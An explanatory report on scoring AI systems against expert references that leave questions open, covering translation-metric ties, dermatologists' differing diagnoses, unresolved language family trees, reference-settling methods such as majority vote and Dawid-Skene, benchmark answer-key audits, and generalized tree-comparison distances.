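# Evaluating AI systems against partially resolved expert judgment

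## What expert judgments leave open

To evaluate an AI system, researchers usually compare its outputs with answers people prepared in advance. For a program that names the animals in photographs, accuracy is the share of its labels that match the human labels. This method works when every item has one right answer, but experts do not always supply one. They may rate two things equal, disagree with each other, or decline to answer because there is too little evidence. The evaluator then has to decide how to score the system's answer.

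Linguists sort the Dravidian languages, a family of about 80 varieties that includes Tamil and Telugu, into four main branches: North, Central, South I and South II. *A Bayesian phylogenetic study of the Dravidian language family* (Kolipakam, Jordan and colleagues, 2018) describes two leading expert accounts in which the ancestral language splits three ways, into North, Central and a joint southern branch, because there is little evidence for anything finer. Glottolog, an online catalogue of the world's languages, has the same three-way split. Researchers test tree-building software against Glottolog's trees. *Beyond cognacy* (Jäger, 2025) used the Glottolog tree as the gold standard for automatically built trees of 974 languages, and *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (Wientzek, 2026) did the same for a neural network's tree of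 3,399 language varieties. Such programs normally produce only two-way splits, so a program might join Central to the southern branch, Central to North, or North to the southern branch. These are three different histories, and the expert tree gives no reason to prefer any of them.

In machine translation, expert scores often don't rank one translation above another. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) studied automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations in place of human raters. It evaluated them against scores from expert translators, who had marked the errors in each translation. The English-to-German data had about 120,000 pairs of translations of the same source text. In 53 percent of those pairs, both translations had the same human score, mostly because the translators had found no error in either. If a metric gives two such translations 0.91 and 0.90,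 it has ranked them, but there is no human ranking to check this against.

Doctors can give too many answers to settle a case. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) includes six dermatologists' opinions on one case, judged from photographs. Each doctor wrote a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that might explain the picture. One listed only melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Two ranked hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, first and melanoma lower down. A fourth ranked hemangioma, melanoma and skin tag equally. The fifth ranked another condition above both hemangioma and melanoma, and the sixth listed neither. Hemangioma leads if we count first places, but melanoma leads by five to four if we count how many doctors listed each condition.

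Ordinary accuracy is undefined in all of these cases because it needs exactly one right answer to match. An evaluator can still get a number by adding a rule, but the result then depends heavily on that rule. Suppose that 100 pairs of translations contain 53 human ties, as in the English–German data, and that a hypothetical metric never gives ties and ranks 40 of the other 47 pairs as the translators did. Its accuracy is 85 percent if the evaluator drops the tied pairs, 40 percent if every ranking of a tied pair counts as a mistake, and 93 percent if every such ranking counts as acceptable. Switching to a correlation does not avoid the problem, because many of the usual statistics are undefined when all the human scores in a group are equal, as Deutsch and colleagues point out.

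In this report, the *reference* is the expert judgment against which an evaluator scores a model's output, such as the Glottolog tree, the translators' scores or the six lists of diagnoses. An *unresolved distinction* is a question that the reference leaves open, through a tie, a disagreement, a set of acceptable answers or an unsplit branching. An output is a *refinement* of the reference if it answers such a question without contradicting anything the reference settles.

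The Dravidian study also includes a conflict with a point that the expert reference settles. The experts group South I and South II together, but in their own analysis of vocabulary from 20 languages, Kolipakam and colleagues found that grouping in only 42 of 18,000 sampled trees. A scoring rule for open questions would therefore not excuse most of those trees, although whether the experts are right about the south is a separate question.

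### Four things that can lie behind an open question

A tie or an unsplit branching looks the same on paper whatever produced it. At least four things can.

A tie may reflect real equality, since two translations without errors can be equally good. Deutsch and colleagues argue that ties from expert translators are more trustworthy than ties in the field's earlier crowdsourced scores. This is most convincing for the 48,000 English–German pairs in which neither translation had an error. In the other 16,000 or so tied pairs, both translations had errors, and the tie may mean only that different mistakes added up to the same score.

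*Missing evidence* is the usual reason that experts leave part of a language classification unresolved. Glottolog's *About Languoids* (2026), which sets out the editors' rules, gives the example of Sawi, a Greater Awyu language. Sawi has no fixed place within its family because experts group those languages by their verb forms and nobody has data on Sawi verbs. Adamawa Fali, in the Volta-Congo group, is a different case. There is plenty of data on it, but linguists have not yet worked out the subgrouping of the whole group, which is a large and complicated problem. Even a resolved branching can rest on little more evidence than an unresolved one, because the editors follow the "least bad" argument for a grouping when no good one exists. For the Mek languages, they chose a proposal based on shared vocabulary, which can reflect borrowing, over one that cited no evidence.

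*Principled disagreement* arises when experts or raters have the same facts but good reasons for different answers. In *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024) ask whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may think of a Green Bay Packers football fan and answer no, while a Dutch rater may think of a Second World War slur and answer yes. Neither has made a mistake. The instructions are ambiguous, meaning they give too little information to fix one interpretation. Instructions can also be vague, when raters understand the question in the same way but have no clear line between yes and no. Many evaluations of language models ignore both possibilities and assume that every item has a single correct response, called a "gold label".

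Finally, *rater error* can occur when people misread a case, lack experience, or struggle with a clumsy labelling tool. The dermatologist who listed neither hemangioma nor melanoma may have made a mistake or noticed something that five colleagues missed. Nobody can tell which from the list alone.

Expert disagreement and a system's poor result can also have the same cause. In Wientzek's tree, Nuclear Trans New Guinea was the most visibly scattered of the large language families, and specialists still dispute its internal grouping. Wientzek suspects that the vocabulary carries only a weak trace of descent. If that is right, the specialists' disagreement and the network's poor result both come from missing evidence, and scoring the network against the specialists' judgments measures very little.

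### Hard and soft polytomies

Biologists who draw family trees of species have long had names for part of this problem. A *polytomy* is a node with more branches than a fully resolved tree allows, meaning more than two children in a rooted tree or more than three branches in an unrooted one. It is *hard* if the lineages really did split at the same time and *soft* if they split in some unknown order. A program that breaks a hard polytomy into two-way splits has added a sequence of events that never happened. If the polytomy is soft, one of the possible sequences of two-way splits is correct, and the program may have found it.

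Telling them apart is difficult, and not only for want of effort. Sayyari and Mirarab (2018), in *Testing for Polytomies in Phylogenetic Species Trees Using Quartet Frequencies*, show why with four species. There are three ways to pair them off. Individual genes have their own family trees, which need not match the tree of the species, and under the standard model the share of genes that do match it is

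p₁ = 1 − (2/3)e^(−x),

while each of the two wrong pairings has a share of (1/3)e^(−x). Here x is the length of the branch that separates the two pairs, measured in generations divided by population size. When x is zero the polytomy is hard, and all three shares are one third. At x = 0.2 they are about 45, 27 and 27 percent. In simulations with a branch of that length, 1,000 genes and realistic errors in the gene trees, the test correctly ruled out a polytomy in 86 percent of runs. But take a branch of ten generations in a population of 100,000. The shares are then 33.34 percent against 33.33, and no realistic number of genes will show the difference. The split had an order, yet Sayyari and Mirarab allow that for most practical purposes one could call it a polytomy. Their test also works in one direction only. It can show that a polytomy is wrong, but a failure to do so may just mean too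 little data.

The data are often insufficient to settle which reading is right, so researchers make different choices. In *On the Accuracy of Language Trees*, Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2011) read the unsplit branchings in an expert catalogue of languages as soft, meaning that they result from a lack of information. *BME-like Quartet Weights for Phylogenetic Trees* (2026) takes the hard reading for its mathematics and notes that the interpretation has to be explicit. The soft reading seems safer for the Dravidian branching, because the linguists themselves give thin evidence as the reason for leaving it unsplit.

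### Annotation and inherent uncertainty

Stutz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about labels. *Annotation uncertainty* comes from fallible or too few annotators, so an evaluator can reduce it with more people, better training or a better tool. *Inherent uncertainty* remains because the evidence does not settle the answer. For example, a photograph may not contain enough information to distinguish hemangioma from melanoma, however many dermatologists examine it.

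These terms do not correspond to the biologists' pair. A soft polytomy can involve either kind of uncertainty, while a hard polytomy, once established, involves none. More linguists working on Adamawa Fali could probably place it, so the doubt there is closer to annotation uncertainty. The doubt about Sawi is inherent, because more linguists looking at the existing data could not place it. But "inherent" is relative to the available evidence. A field trip could record Sawi verbs, and in a clinic the doctor would ask questions and order tests.

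In practice, an evaluator sees only that annotators disagree and has to guess why. Having many annotators helps a little. About 50 people labelled each test image in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and Stutz and colleagues found only 178 images whose most likely label was less than 99 percent certain. They reason that with that many annotators, the remaining doubt probably comes from the images themselves. An evaluator with six dermatologists per case can't make the same inference.

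The comparison also suggests that open references become more common as the judging gets harder, from a small fraction of the everyday photographs to at least a quarter of the dermatology cases. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. Open references are common in such tasks because people who cannot fully check a long program or a research plan will often disagree about it or be unable to say which of two versions is better.

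### Counting pairs

Most of the scoring rules start from the same simple count. Take every possible pair of items, n(n − 1)/2 of them for n items, and compare how the human and the model order each pair. There are five possibilities:

- C, the *concordant* pairs, which human and model order the same way;
- D, the *discordant* pairs, which they order opposite ways;
- T_h, the pairs tied only by the human;
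- T_m, the pairs tied only by the model;
- T_hm, the pairs tied by both.

Suppose a translator scores four translations, P, Q, R and S, as 5, 5, 5 and 3, where higher is better, and a model scores them as 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7. The four translations form six pairs.

| Pair | Translator | Model | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q | equal | equal | T_hm |
| P, R | equal | P better | T_h |
| Q, R | equal | Q better | T_h |
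| P, S | P better | P better | C |
| Q, S | Q better | Q better | C |
| R, S | R better | S better | D |

So C = 2, D = 1, T_h = 2, T_m = 0 and T_hm = 1. If the model had given R and S the same score, the last pair would have counted toward T_m instead of D. The unresolved distinctions are the three pairs that the translator tied, and the model ranked two of them.

A similar count works for trees, using small groups of leaves instead of pairs. In *Comparing and Aggregating Partially Resolved Trees*, Bansal, Dong and Fernández-Baca (2009) liken a fully split tree to a ranking without ties, and a tree with polytomies to a ranking with ties.

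What the two T_h pairs should cost the model is where the main views part.

- An evaluator can settle the reference first, by going back to the experts and asking whether P, Q and R really are equal.
- Another approach leaves the reference as it is and either counts only contradictions, here the pair R and S, or puts a fixed price on each open question that the model answers.
- A third rewards correct ties, so that the model gains credit for P and Q and loses it for the two equal pairs that it ranked.
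- Where several experts have judged the same item, the evaluator can keep all their answers and score the model against that range.
- Or the evaluator can give up on a single figure and report a range of scores, from the lowest to the highest that the open questions allow.

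## Settling the reference before scoring

The most direct way to deal with an unresolved distinction is to resolve it before scoring any model. The evaluator reduces the experts' judgments to one answer per item and can then use ordinary accuracy.

Settling the reference first makes sense because many questions have a true answer even when experts disagree about it. A rib is either broken or not, however three radiologists read the X-ray. A single answer key also lets laboratories compare their systems' results without first agreeing on a rule for ties. And much disagreement is simply error. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) asked radiologists to read chest X-rays separately and then discuss their differences. When one reader had spotted a fracture that the others had missed, the others generally agreed once they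 knew about it, so keeping the original disagreement in the reference would usually have preserved an oversight.

### Majority vote

The simplest method is to take the answer that most experts gave. If three experts are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time.

Duggan and colleagues measured how much voting helps in practice. Two separate panels of three radiologists read each of about 1,100 X-rays for six findings. The table gives the agreement between the two sides as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the labels have no reliability.

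| Finding | Single readers | Majority of three | Any one of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (cloudy patches in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

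Majority votes agreed with each other better than single readers did on every finding, but they still agreed poorly on edema and nodules. For fractures, the best rule was to count one as present if any of the three readers reported it. This makes sense because readers mostly differ on fractures when some of them miss one. The same rule didn't help with airspace opacity, where readers see the same patch and disagree about what it is. Choosing a voting rule therefore requires a view about why the experts disagree.

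A vote can also fail to produce a winner. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists graded photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. They were unanimous on 56 percent of the images and split two to one on 39 percent. On the other 5 percent, all three gave different grades.

Even a unanimous vote can be wrong if everyone misses the same thing. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. The annotators agreed on 77 percent of the sections that made a claim, and in all but six of those they agreed there was no error. A language model then flagged hundreds more sections. When medical experts reviewed the 834 sections in doubt, they judged that most contained an error, and in 70 percent of the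 comparisons they found an error the first annotator had missed. The experts saw only sections already under suspicion, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. Still, a majority vote of the first annotators would have missed many errors that the experts confirmed.

### Adjudication

In *adjudication*, experts settle disputed cases by discussing them or handing them to someone senior. Some projects, such as *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutoring systems, do both. Early on, pairs of annotators discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher decided the ones they could not resolve. Later, three people labelled each of 3,600 items, and the senior researcher decided the 152 on which all three differed. Adjudication of this kind always produces an answer, but for the items a senior person decides, the reference is only as good as that one person's judgment.

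Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) measured how much disagreement discussion removes in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*. They divided 36 sleep technologists into panels of three, and each panel classified every 30-second window of one patient's overnight recording as one of five sleep stages. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows. Each expert then reviewed the disputed windows once, in turn, and could see the others' classifications and reasons. This settled 63 percent of the disputes and left 1,667 windows unresolved, or 16 percent of the total.

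The radiologists did better, settling 88 percent of their disagreements within two rounds. But each could reread a disputed image twice, and most of their questions had only two possible answers.

The sleep study also suggests why disputes last. For each decision, the technologists had to cite a rule from the official guidelines and say whether the recording showed the features the rule requires. Disputes were most likely to persist when panel members differed over a particular feature, above all slow-wave activity. These differences predicted the outcome better than the panel members' backgrounds did. More discussion may not help in such cases if the guidelines don't define the feature clearly enough.

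Agreement within a panel is also weaker evidence of a right answer than it looks. Compared with taking each panel's majority vote, discussion made the two panels of radiologists agree with each other noticeably more on fractures and edema. Their agreement changed little or not at all on enlarged hearts, opacities and collapsed lungs, and fell slightly on nodules. In one case, both panels discussed a possible collapsed lung and reached opposite conclusions. An evaluator with only one panel would have recorded a consensus without knowing that a second panel would disagree.

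Social pressure can produce agreement too. In early face-to-face sessions, Schaekermann and colleagues saw the most dominant experts sway the others, so they hid the experts' identities in the main study. Duggan and colleagues did the same. But anonymity doesn't remove the underlying differences. When Cecil and Freedman gave the same sections to two medical experts, the experts disagreed on 19 percent of them. Pairs of professional fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence, disagreed on 33 percent.

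### Weighting experts by their reliability

A majority vote counts every expert equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records even when nobody knows the true answers.

Their model gives each expert a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the expert gives each answer for each true class. The entry πₖ(c, a) is the probability that expert k answers a when the truth is c. A dermatologist who overdiagnoses melanoma would have a high value for π(harmless, melanoma) and a low one for π(melanoma, harmless). A diagnosis of "melanoma" from that doctor is weak evidence, while "harmless" is strong evidence, a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide.

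Let p(c) be the share of all items whose true class is c, and aᵢₖ the answer that expert k gave on item i. The probability of all the answers on item i, known as the likelihood, is then

Lᵢ = Σ_c p(c) × Πₖ πₖ(c, aᵢₖ).

For each possible truth, the model multiplies the experts' probabilities together, then adds up the results. The likelihood of the whole data set is the product of the Lᵢ, and the aim is to find the values of p and π that maximize it.

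This looks circular, because we need the true answers to measure the experts and reliable experts to find the true answers. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm gets around the problem by starting from a guess, often the majority vote, and alternating between two steps. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, describes them in this order:

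- The E-step takes the current confusion matrices as correct and works out the probability of each class for each item: qᵢ(c) = p(c) × Πₖ πₖ(c, aᵢₖ) / Lᵢ.
- The M-step takes those probabilities as correct and re-estimates the experts. The new πₖ(c, a) is the sum of qᵢ(c) over the items on which expert k answered a, divided by the sum of qᵢ(c) over all the items that the expert judged. The new p(c) is the average of qᵢ(c).

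The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best overall.

Suppose three experts have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever answer is true, and they vote yes, no and no. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If the true answer is yes, the first expert is right and the other two are wrong, so these votes have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the true answer is no, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The majority voted no, but the model gives yes a probability of 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8. It would take six no votes from experts with an accuracy of 0.6 to outweigh the first expert's yes.

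An evaluator could keep that 0.8 as a measure of doubt, as some later methods do. Settling the reference means rounding it to yes.

### When the minority is right

The model assumes that each item has one true class and that experts err independently given that class. Both assumptions are unreliable for items that experts dispute.

If experts A and B agree on all 100 yes-or-no items and C disagrees with them on 20, the model fits these votes perfectly by treating A and B as infallible and C as 80 percent accurate. But A and B may have learned the same mistake from the same teacher, in which case C was right all 20 times. The votes would be the same either way, so the evaluator needs outside evidence, such as items with known answers, to tell which is true.

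A minority reading can also be justified without anybody being wrong, as when Dutch and American raters understand "Cheesehead" differently. With nine Americans and one Dutch rater, the model would attribute most such disagreements to the Dutch rater's unreliability and so give that rater less weight on other sentences, including ones where the Dutch reading is the relevant one.

The model can also assign far too high a probability to one answer. If 100 dermatologists, each with an estimated accuracy of 0.6, split 60 to 40 between two conditions over a photograph, the odds in favour of the majority, with an even prior, are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The resulting probability of more than 99.9 percent is correct if the 40 made independent mistakes, but far too high if the photograph doesn't show enough to tell the conditions apart, and adding more dermatologists who split the same way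 raises it further. Evaluators who think the split is informative keep it as a *soft label*, the share of experts who gave each answer.

The method is still a good way to find careless or badly trained annotators when the questions are clear, but it treats all disagreement as error.

### Auditing the answer key

Recent audits of AI benchmarks are the strongest evidence for settling references carefully, because they found many clear errors in answer keys that developers had relied on.

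Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions that experts wrote to test the strongest language models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had specialists check the questions and answers, and had language models attempt each question as an extra check. They passed only 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had a fault only in the worked explanation, which evaluators don't normally use, so the effect on scores is smaller than these figures suggest.

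Model scores rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points on the whole exam. GPT-5.2, for instance, went from 33 to 43 percent, and from 14 to 52 percent on questions where the auditors had changed the wording or the answer. Part of that larger jump probably comes from how the auditors looked for faults, since they were more likely to examine an answer that strong models kept contradicting. The models' ranking changed less than their scores. None of the seven models in the main results overtook another on the whole exam, although GPT-5.2 moved from third to first on the corrected questions.

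In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check six benchmarks. One question in the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. Neither quantity can be negative, so their ratio can't be either, yet the answer key gave −√2. The correct answer is 2 − √2, which the model had found.

GPT-5.6-Sol failed every attempt on 98 of the 202 text-only questions, and the physicists reviewed those 98. They blamed the question or answer key in 86 cases, the automatic grader in 4 and the model in 8. After the team dropped the 86 faulty questions, the model's average score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent.

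That rise should be interpreted with care because the physicists checked only questions that the model had failed. Any wrong answer keys that the model happened to match stayed in the test, and removing failed questions automatically raises the average. If the model had originally scored zero on all 86 deleted questions, deleting them would by itself have raised its average to about 82 percent. The deletions were justified if the questions were faulty, but the new score is for a set of questions that is easier for this model.

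A better test is CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids. The experts checked every question, found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent. Dropping one question can't explain much of that rise, but the repairs could have made some questions easier, even though the experts tried to avoid it.

In the audit, two reviewers judged 196 of the failed questions across four of the benchmarks and disagreed on 56. In 34 of these, they agreed that the model was not at fault and differed only over whether the benchmark or the grader was. A third reviewer settled all 56. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review by an AI system, which is a separate problem if evaluators then use the key to score AI systems.

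A benchmark may also need checking more than once. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to fix faulty tasks in an earlier test of programming ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation, after experienced engineers had judged 249 of the replacement's 731 tasks to be broken. A common fault was a test that required details the instructions had left unspecified, and so rejected programs that worked.

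### Dropping or rewriting ambiguous items

Defenders of single answers argue that questions with no single right answer are bad test items, which the evaluator should rewrite or remove. *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that predict faults in industrial machines, follows this policy. When two specialists differed widely over a scenario, they reread it and then, if necessary, discussed it with a third person. If they still couldn't agree on a revised version, they rejected the scenario.

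Rewriting an ambiguous question often works well. One physics question in the audit by Ansari and colleagues asked for the energy of a magnetic system without saying which of two common conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four. An expert added the missing equation, which left the question with one answer. The physics stayed the same, but the new version no longer tests whether a model notices missing information.

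Dropping an item loses more information. Another question in the same audit asked how long an electron took to reach a detector, but gave no distance or speed. The keyed answer was 33 nanoseconds. GPT-5.6-Sol answered that the information was insufficient, and the reviewer agreed. The team excluded the question, so the model got no credit for the right response, and a model that had guessed 33 would not have been penalized.

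Medical evaluations have the same gap. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) tested an AI system on questions about cancer patients' records. It excluded a question if both annotators declined to answer it, or if the senior haematologist who settled disputes declined. The score therefore doesn't cover these questions, which may be the ones where a confident answer is most dangerous. *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy* excluded any eye that three ophthalmologists graded three different ways, although a clinic would still have to assess those patients.

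The unresolved items dropped from the test are not a random sample either. In the sleep study, the odds that a dispute would stay unresolved were about two and a half times as high for patients with Parkinson's disease as for healthy ones, after adjusting for the other factors the researchers measured. The study had only three patients with Parkinson's, each with a different panel, so differences between panels may explain part of this. But if the pattern holds, a test without the unresolved windows would be least informative about the patients whose sleep is hardest to read.

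Dropping every uncertain question from Humanity's Last Exam would change it in a similar way, tilting it towards subjects where answers are easy to verify. Among the questions that did not pass the first check, the auditors found more than 92 percent of the problem statements in mathematics and biology to be valid. In engineering and the humanities, the figure was between 22 and 27 percent, and most of the rest were uncertain rather than wrong. Zhai and colleagues published the 689 uncertain questions as a separate set, with a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

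## Comparing trees when the expert tree is unresolved

Some references stay partly unresolved however carefully the experts work on them. Parts of the Dravidian tree, for example, are unresolved because evidence is missing, and experts can't supply that evidence by voting or discussing it. To score a program's tree against the experts' tree, an evaluator has to leave those parts unresolved and decide how much to penalize the program for resolving them.

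When a program resolves a part of the tree that the experts left unresolved, one option is to give no penalty, because the experts have given no grounds for calling any of the possible splits wrong. The other is to give a fixed penalty each time, because the program may be guessing or the languages may really have split at the same time. Both options build on two standard ways of counting the differences between trees.

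### Counting splits and quartets

Cutting an internal branch of a tree divides its leaves into two groups. This division is a *split*. The *Robinson-Foulds distance* counts the splits that only one of the two trees contains. In the version that Pompei and colleagues use, which runs from 0 to 1, it is

RF = (i₁ + i₂ − 2e) / (i₁ + i₂),

where i₁ and i₂ are the numbers of internal branches in the two trees and e is the number of splits they share.

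The *quartet distance* looks at every set of four leaves, or *quartet*, instead. A tree either separates the four leaves into two pairs, which makes the quartet a *butterfly*, or joins all four at one point, which makes it a *star*. There are three possible butterflies for any four leaves. When we compare an expert tree with an inferred one, each quartet falls into one of five groups, much like the pairs in a ranking:

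- C, butterflies that are the same in both trees;
- D, butterflies that differ between the trees;
- R₁, quartets that only the expert tree resolves;
- R₂, quartets that only the inferred tree resolves;
- U, stars in both trees.

The quartet distance is the share of all quartets on which the trees differ in any way:

QD = (D + R₁ + R₂) / (C + D + R₁ + R₂ + U).

The Robinson-Foulds and quartet distances can differ greatly for the same mistake. If one language is in the wrong place, every split on the path between its wrong and right positions is wrong, but most quartets don't include that language. *Computational Approaches for Integrating out Subjectivity in Cognate Synonym Selection* (Häuser, Jäger and Stamatakis, 2024) gives the example of a balanced tree with 16 leaves. When two leaves from neighbouring groups change places, the Robinson-Foulds distance is 0.15 and the quartet distance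 is 0.03.

Both distances penalize a program for resolving what the experts left open. If the expert tree has a three-way split and the program's tree has only two-way splits, the program's extra branches count as errors even when they don't contradict the expert tree.

### Charging nothing for a gap

Pompei and colleagues used the Ethnologue catalogue as their reference. They read its unresolved branchings as soft, so they changed both distances to count only contradictions of the reference tree.

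The *generalized Robinson-Foulds score* (GRF) is the share of the inferred tree's splits that are incompatible with the expert tree. Two splits are compatible if one side of the first fits inside one side of the second. A split that is missing from the expert tree therefore does not count against the inferred tree if it is compatible with every split in the expert tree.

The *generalized quartet distance* (GQD) is the number of quartets that the two trees split differently, divided by the number of butterflies in the expert tree:

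GQD = D / (C + D + R₁).

This drops unresolved questions from the test, as some of the benchmark builders did, but one quartet at a time, keeping every language in the tree.

For example, suppose that experts are building a tree with five leaves and are sure only that a and b belong together, apart from c, d and e. Their tree has the single split ab|cde. One program returns ((a,b),c,(d,e)), which keeps that pair and also joins d with e, so its tree is a refinement of the experts' tree. Another returns ((a,c),b,(d,e)), which breaks up the experts' pair. The table shows how each tree pairs the leaves in each quartet.

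| Quartet | Expert tree | ((a,b),c,(d,e)) | ((a,c),b,(d,e)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a with b | a with b | a with c |
| a, b, c, e | a with b | a with b | a with c |
| a, b, d, e | a with b | a with b | a with b |
| a, c, d, e | star | d with e | d with e |
| b, c, d, e | star | d with e | d with e |

The expert tree has three butterflies and two stars. The refinement matches all three butterflies but resolves both stars, so its quartet distance is 2/5 and its GQD is 0. The second tree also resolves both stars but gets two of the three butterflies wrong, so its quartet distance is 4/5 and its GQD is 2/3.

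A third program might return a star, with all five leaves joined at one point. The star differs from the expert tree on the three quartets that the experts resolved, so its quartet distance is 3/5. But its GQD is 0, the best possible score, because it resolves no quartets and so can't resolve any differently from the experts.

| Inferred tree | RF | GRF | Quartet distance | GQD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
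| ((a,b),c,(d,e)) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| ((a,c),b,(d,e)) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Star | 1 | undefined | 0.6 | 0 |

The GRF of the star is undefined because the star has no splits to check. None of this affected Pompei and colleagues, whose programs always produced binary trees. The standard quartet distance has the opposite fault. It reasonably places the star closer to the expert tree than the second program's tree is, but it cannot give any binary tree a score below 0.4, even the true history.

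### Results on language trees

Pompei and colleagues used word lists for 49 language families from the Automated Similarity Judgment Program, a worldwide database. They measured the distance between two languages by counting the letters they had to insert, delete or replace to turn one language's words into the other's. They calculated these distances in two ways and ran three tree-building programs on each set, so every family had six trees to compare with Ethnologue's.

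The average disagreement with the expert trees was about 45 percent by the standard quartet distance and reportedly under 10 percent by the generalized quartet distance (GQD). The scores listed for the individual families average about 12 percent GQD for the best method, but the drop is large either way. In the Oto-Manguean family of Mexico, the best method's tree had a quartet distance of 0.38 from the expert tree but a GQD of 0.0015, because almost all of its apparent errors were quartets that Ethnologue had left unresolved.

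The correlations also support the change. With the best method, the correlation between the standard quartet distance and how fully Ethnologue resolved a family was −0.67, so a program tended to look worse where the experts had resolved less. For the GQD, the correlation was only 0.14. The GRF did less well, with a correlation of 0.35 in the opposite direction from the standard distance's. This was partly because families with no resolved structure automatically get a zero, and without them the correlation fell to 0.16.

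The next table gives the average scores of the best method, which corrected the word distances for chance resemblance, and of randomly built trees.

| Region | GQD, best method | GQD, random trees | GRF, best method | GRF, random trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Eurasia | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Pacific | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Americas | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

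The programs did much better than chance, and the two scores together show what kind of mistakes they made. For Indo-European, 31 percent of the inferred splits contradicted the expert tree, but only 7 percent of the resolved quartets were wrong. This suggests that the program got the large groups right and misplaced languages within or between smaller ones.

The error scores for 305 Austronesian languages also fell as the team added words to the lists, and most of the improvement came from the first 40 or 50 words.

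### Why a coarse reference needs a random baseline

A low generalized score can mean that the program did well or that the expert classification is coarse. Pompei and colleagues included the random trees because it is easier to be consistent with a coarse classification than with a fine one.

When a family's expert tree is completely unresolved (a star), every program gets a GQD of 0, and so does a random tree. Five of the 49 families are like this, three of them in the Pacific. Removing them raises the best method's average GQD from about 12 to 14 percent and the random trees' average from 56 to 63 percent. These families also exaggerate the difference between GQD and the standard distance, because every binary tree gets the worst possible standard distance, 1, when the expert tree is a star. Without them, the average standard distance falls from about 44 to 38 percent. Häuser and colleagues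 avoided the problem by leaving out any dataset whose reference tree was a star.

A random binary tree has an expected GQD of 2/3, however coarse the reference is, provided the reference resolves at least one quartet. The random tree resolves each quartet into one of three equally likely butterflies, so it disagrees with the reference on any quartet the reference resolves with probability 2/3.

Unlike the expected GQD, the expected GRF of a random tree depends on how resolved the expert tree is. The GRF divides by the number of splits in the inferred tree, and few of those splits can conflict with a coarse expert tree. In the five-leaf example, a random binary tree has an expected GRF of 0.6. If the experts also separated d and e from the rest, this would rise to 0.8, while the expected GQD would stay at 2/3. In the language data, random trees had an average GRF of 0.99 for Niger-Congo but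 only 0.41 for Great Andamanese, a family with ten languages in the database. A GRF of 0.3 would therefore be excellent for Niger-Congo but modest for Great Andamanese.

Coarse references also make the GQD sensitive to the placement of a few languages. The Great Andamanese scores imply that Ethnologue resolves 28 of the 210 quartets, the same number as a tree that only separates one pair of languages from the other eight. The programs split 19 of those 28 differently from Ethnologue, giving a GQD of 0.68, slightly worse than chance. That score depends on where the programs put two languages, so it does not by itself show a serious failure across the whole family.

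A score of 2/3 is also close to the worst possible for a large, fully resolved tree. Snir, Weissberg and Yuster (2021), in *On the quartet distance given partial information*, describe a long-standing conjecture that two large binary trees can never disagree on much more than two thirds of their quartets. Other mathematicians have proved an upper limit of about 69 percent. So a program that scores 0.33 on such a tree is about halfway to the worst possible result, even though the scale appears to run to 1.

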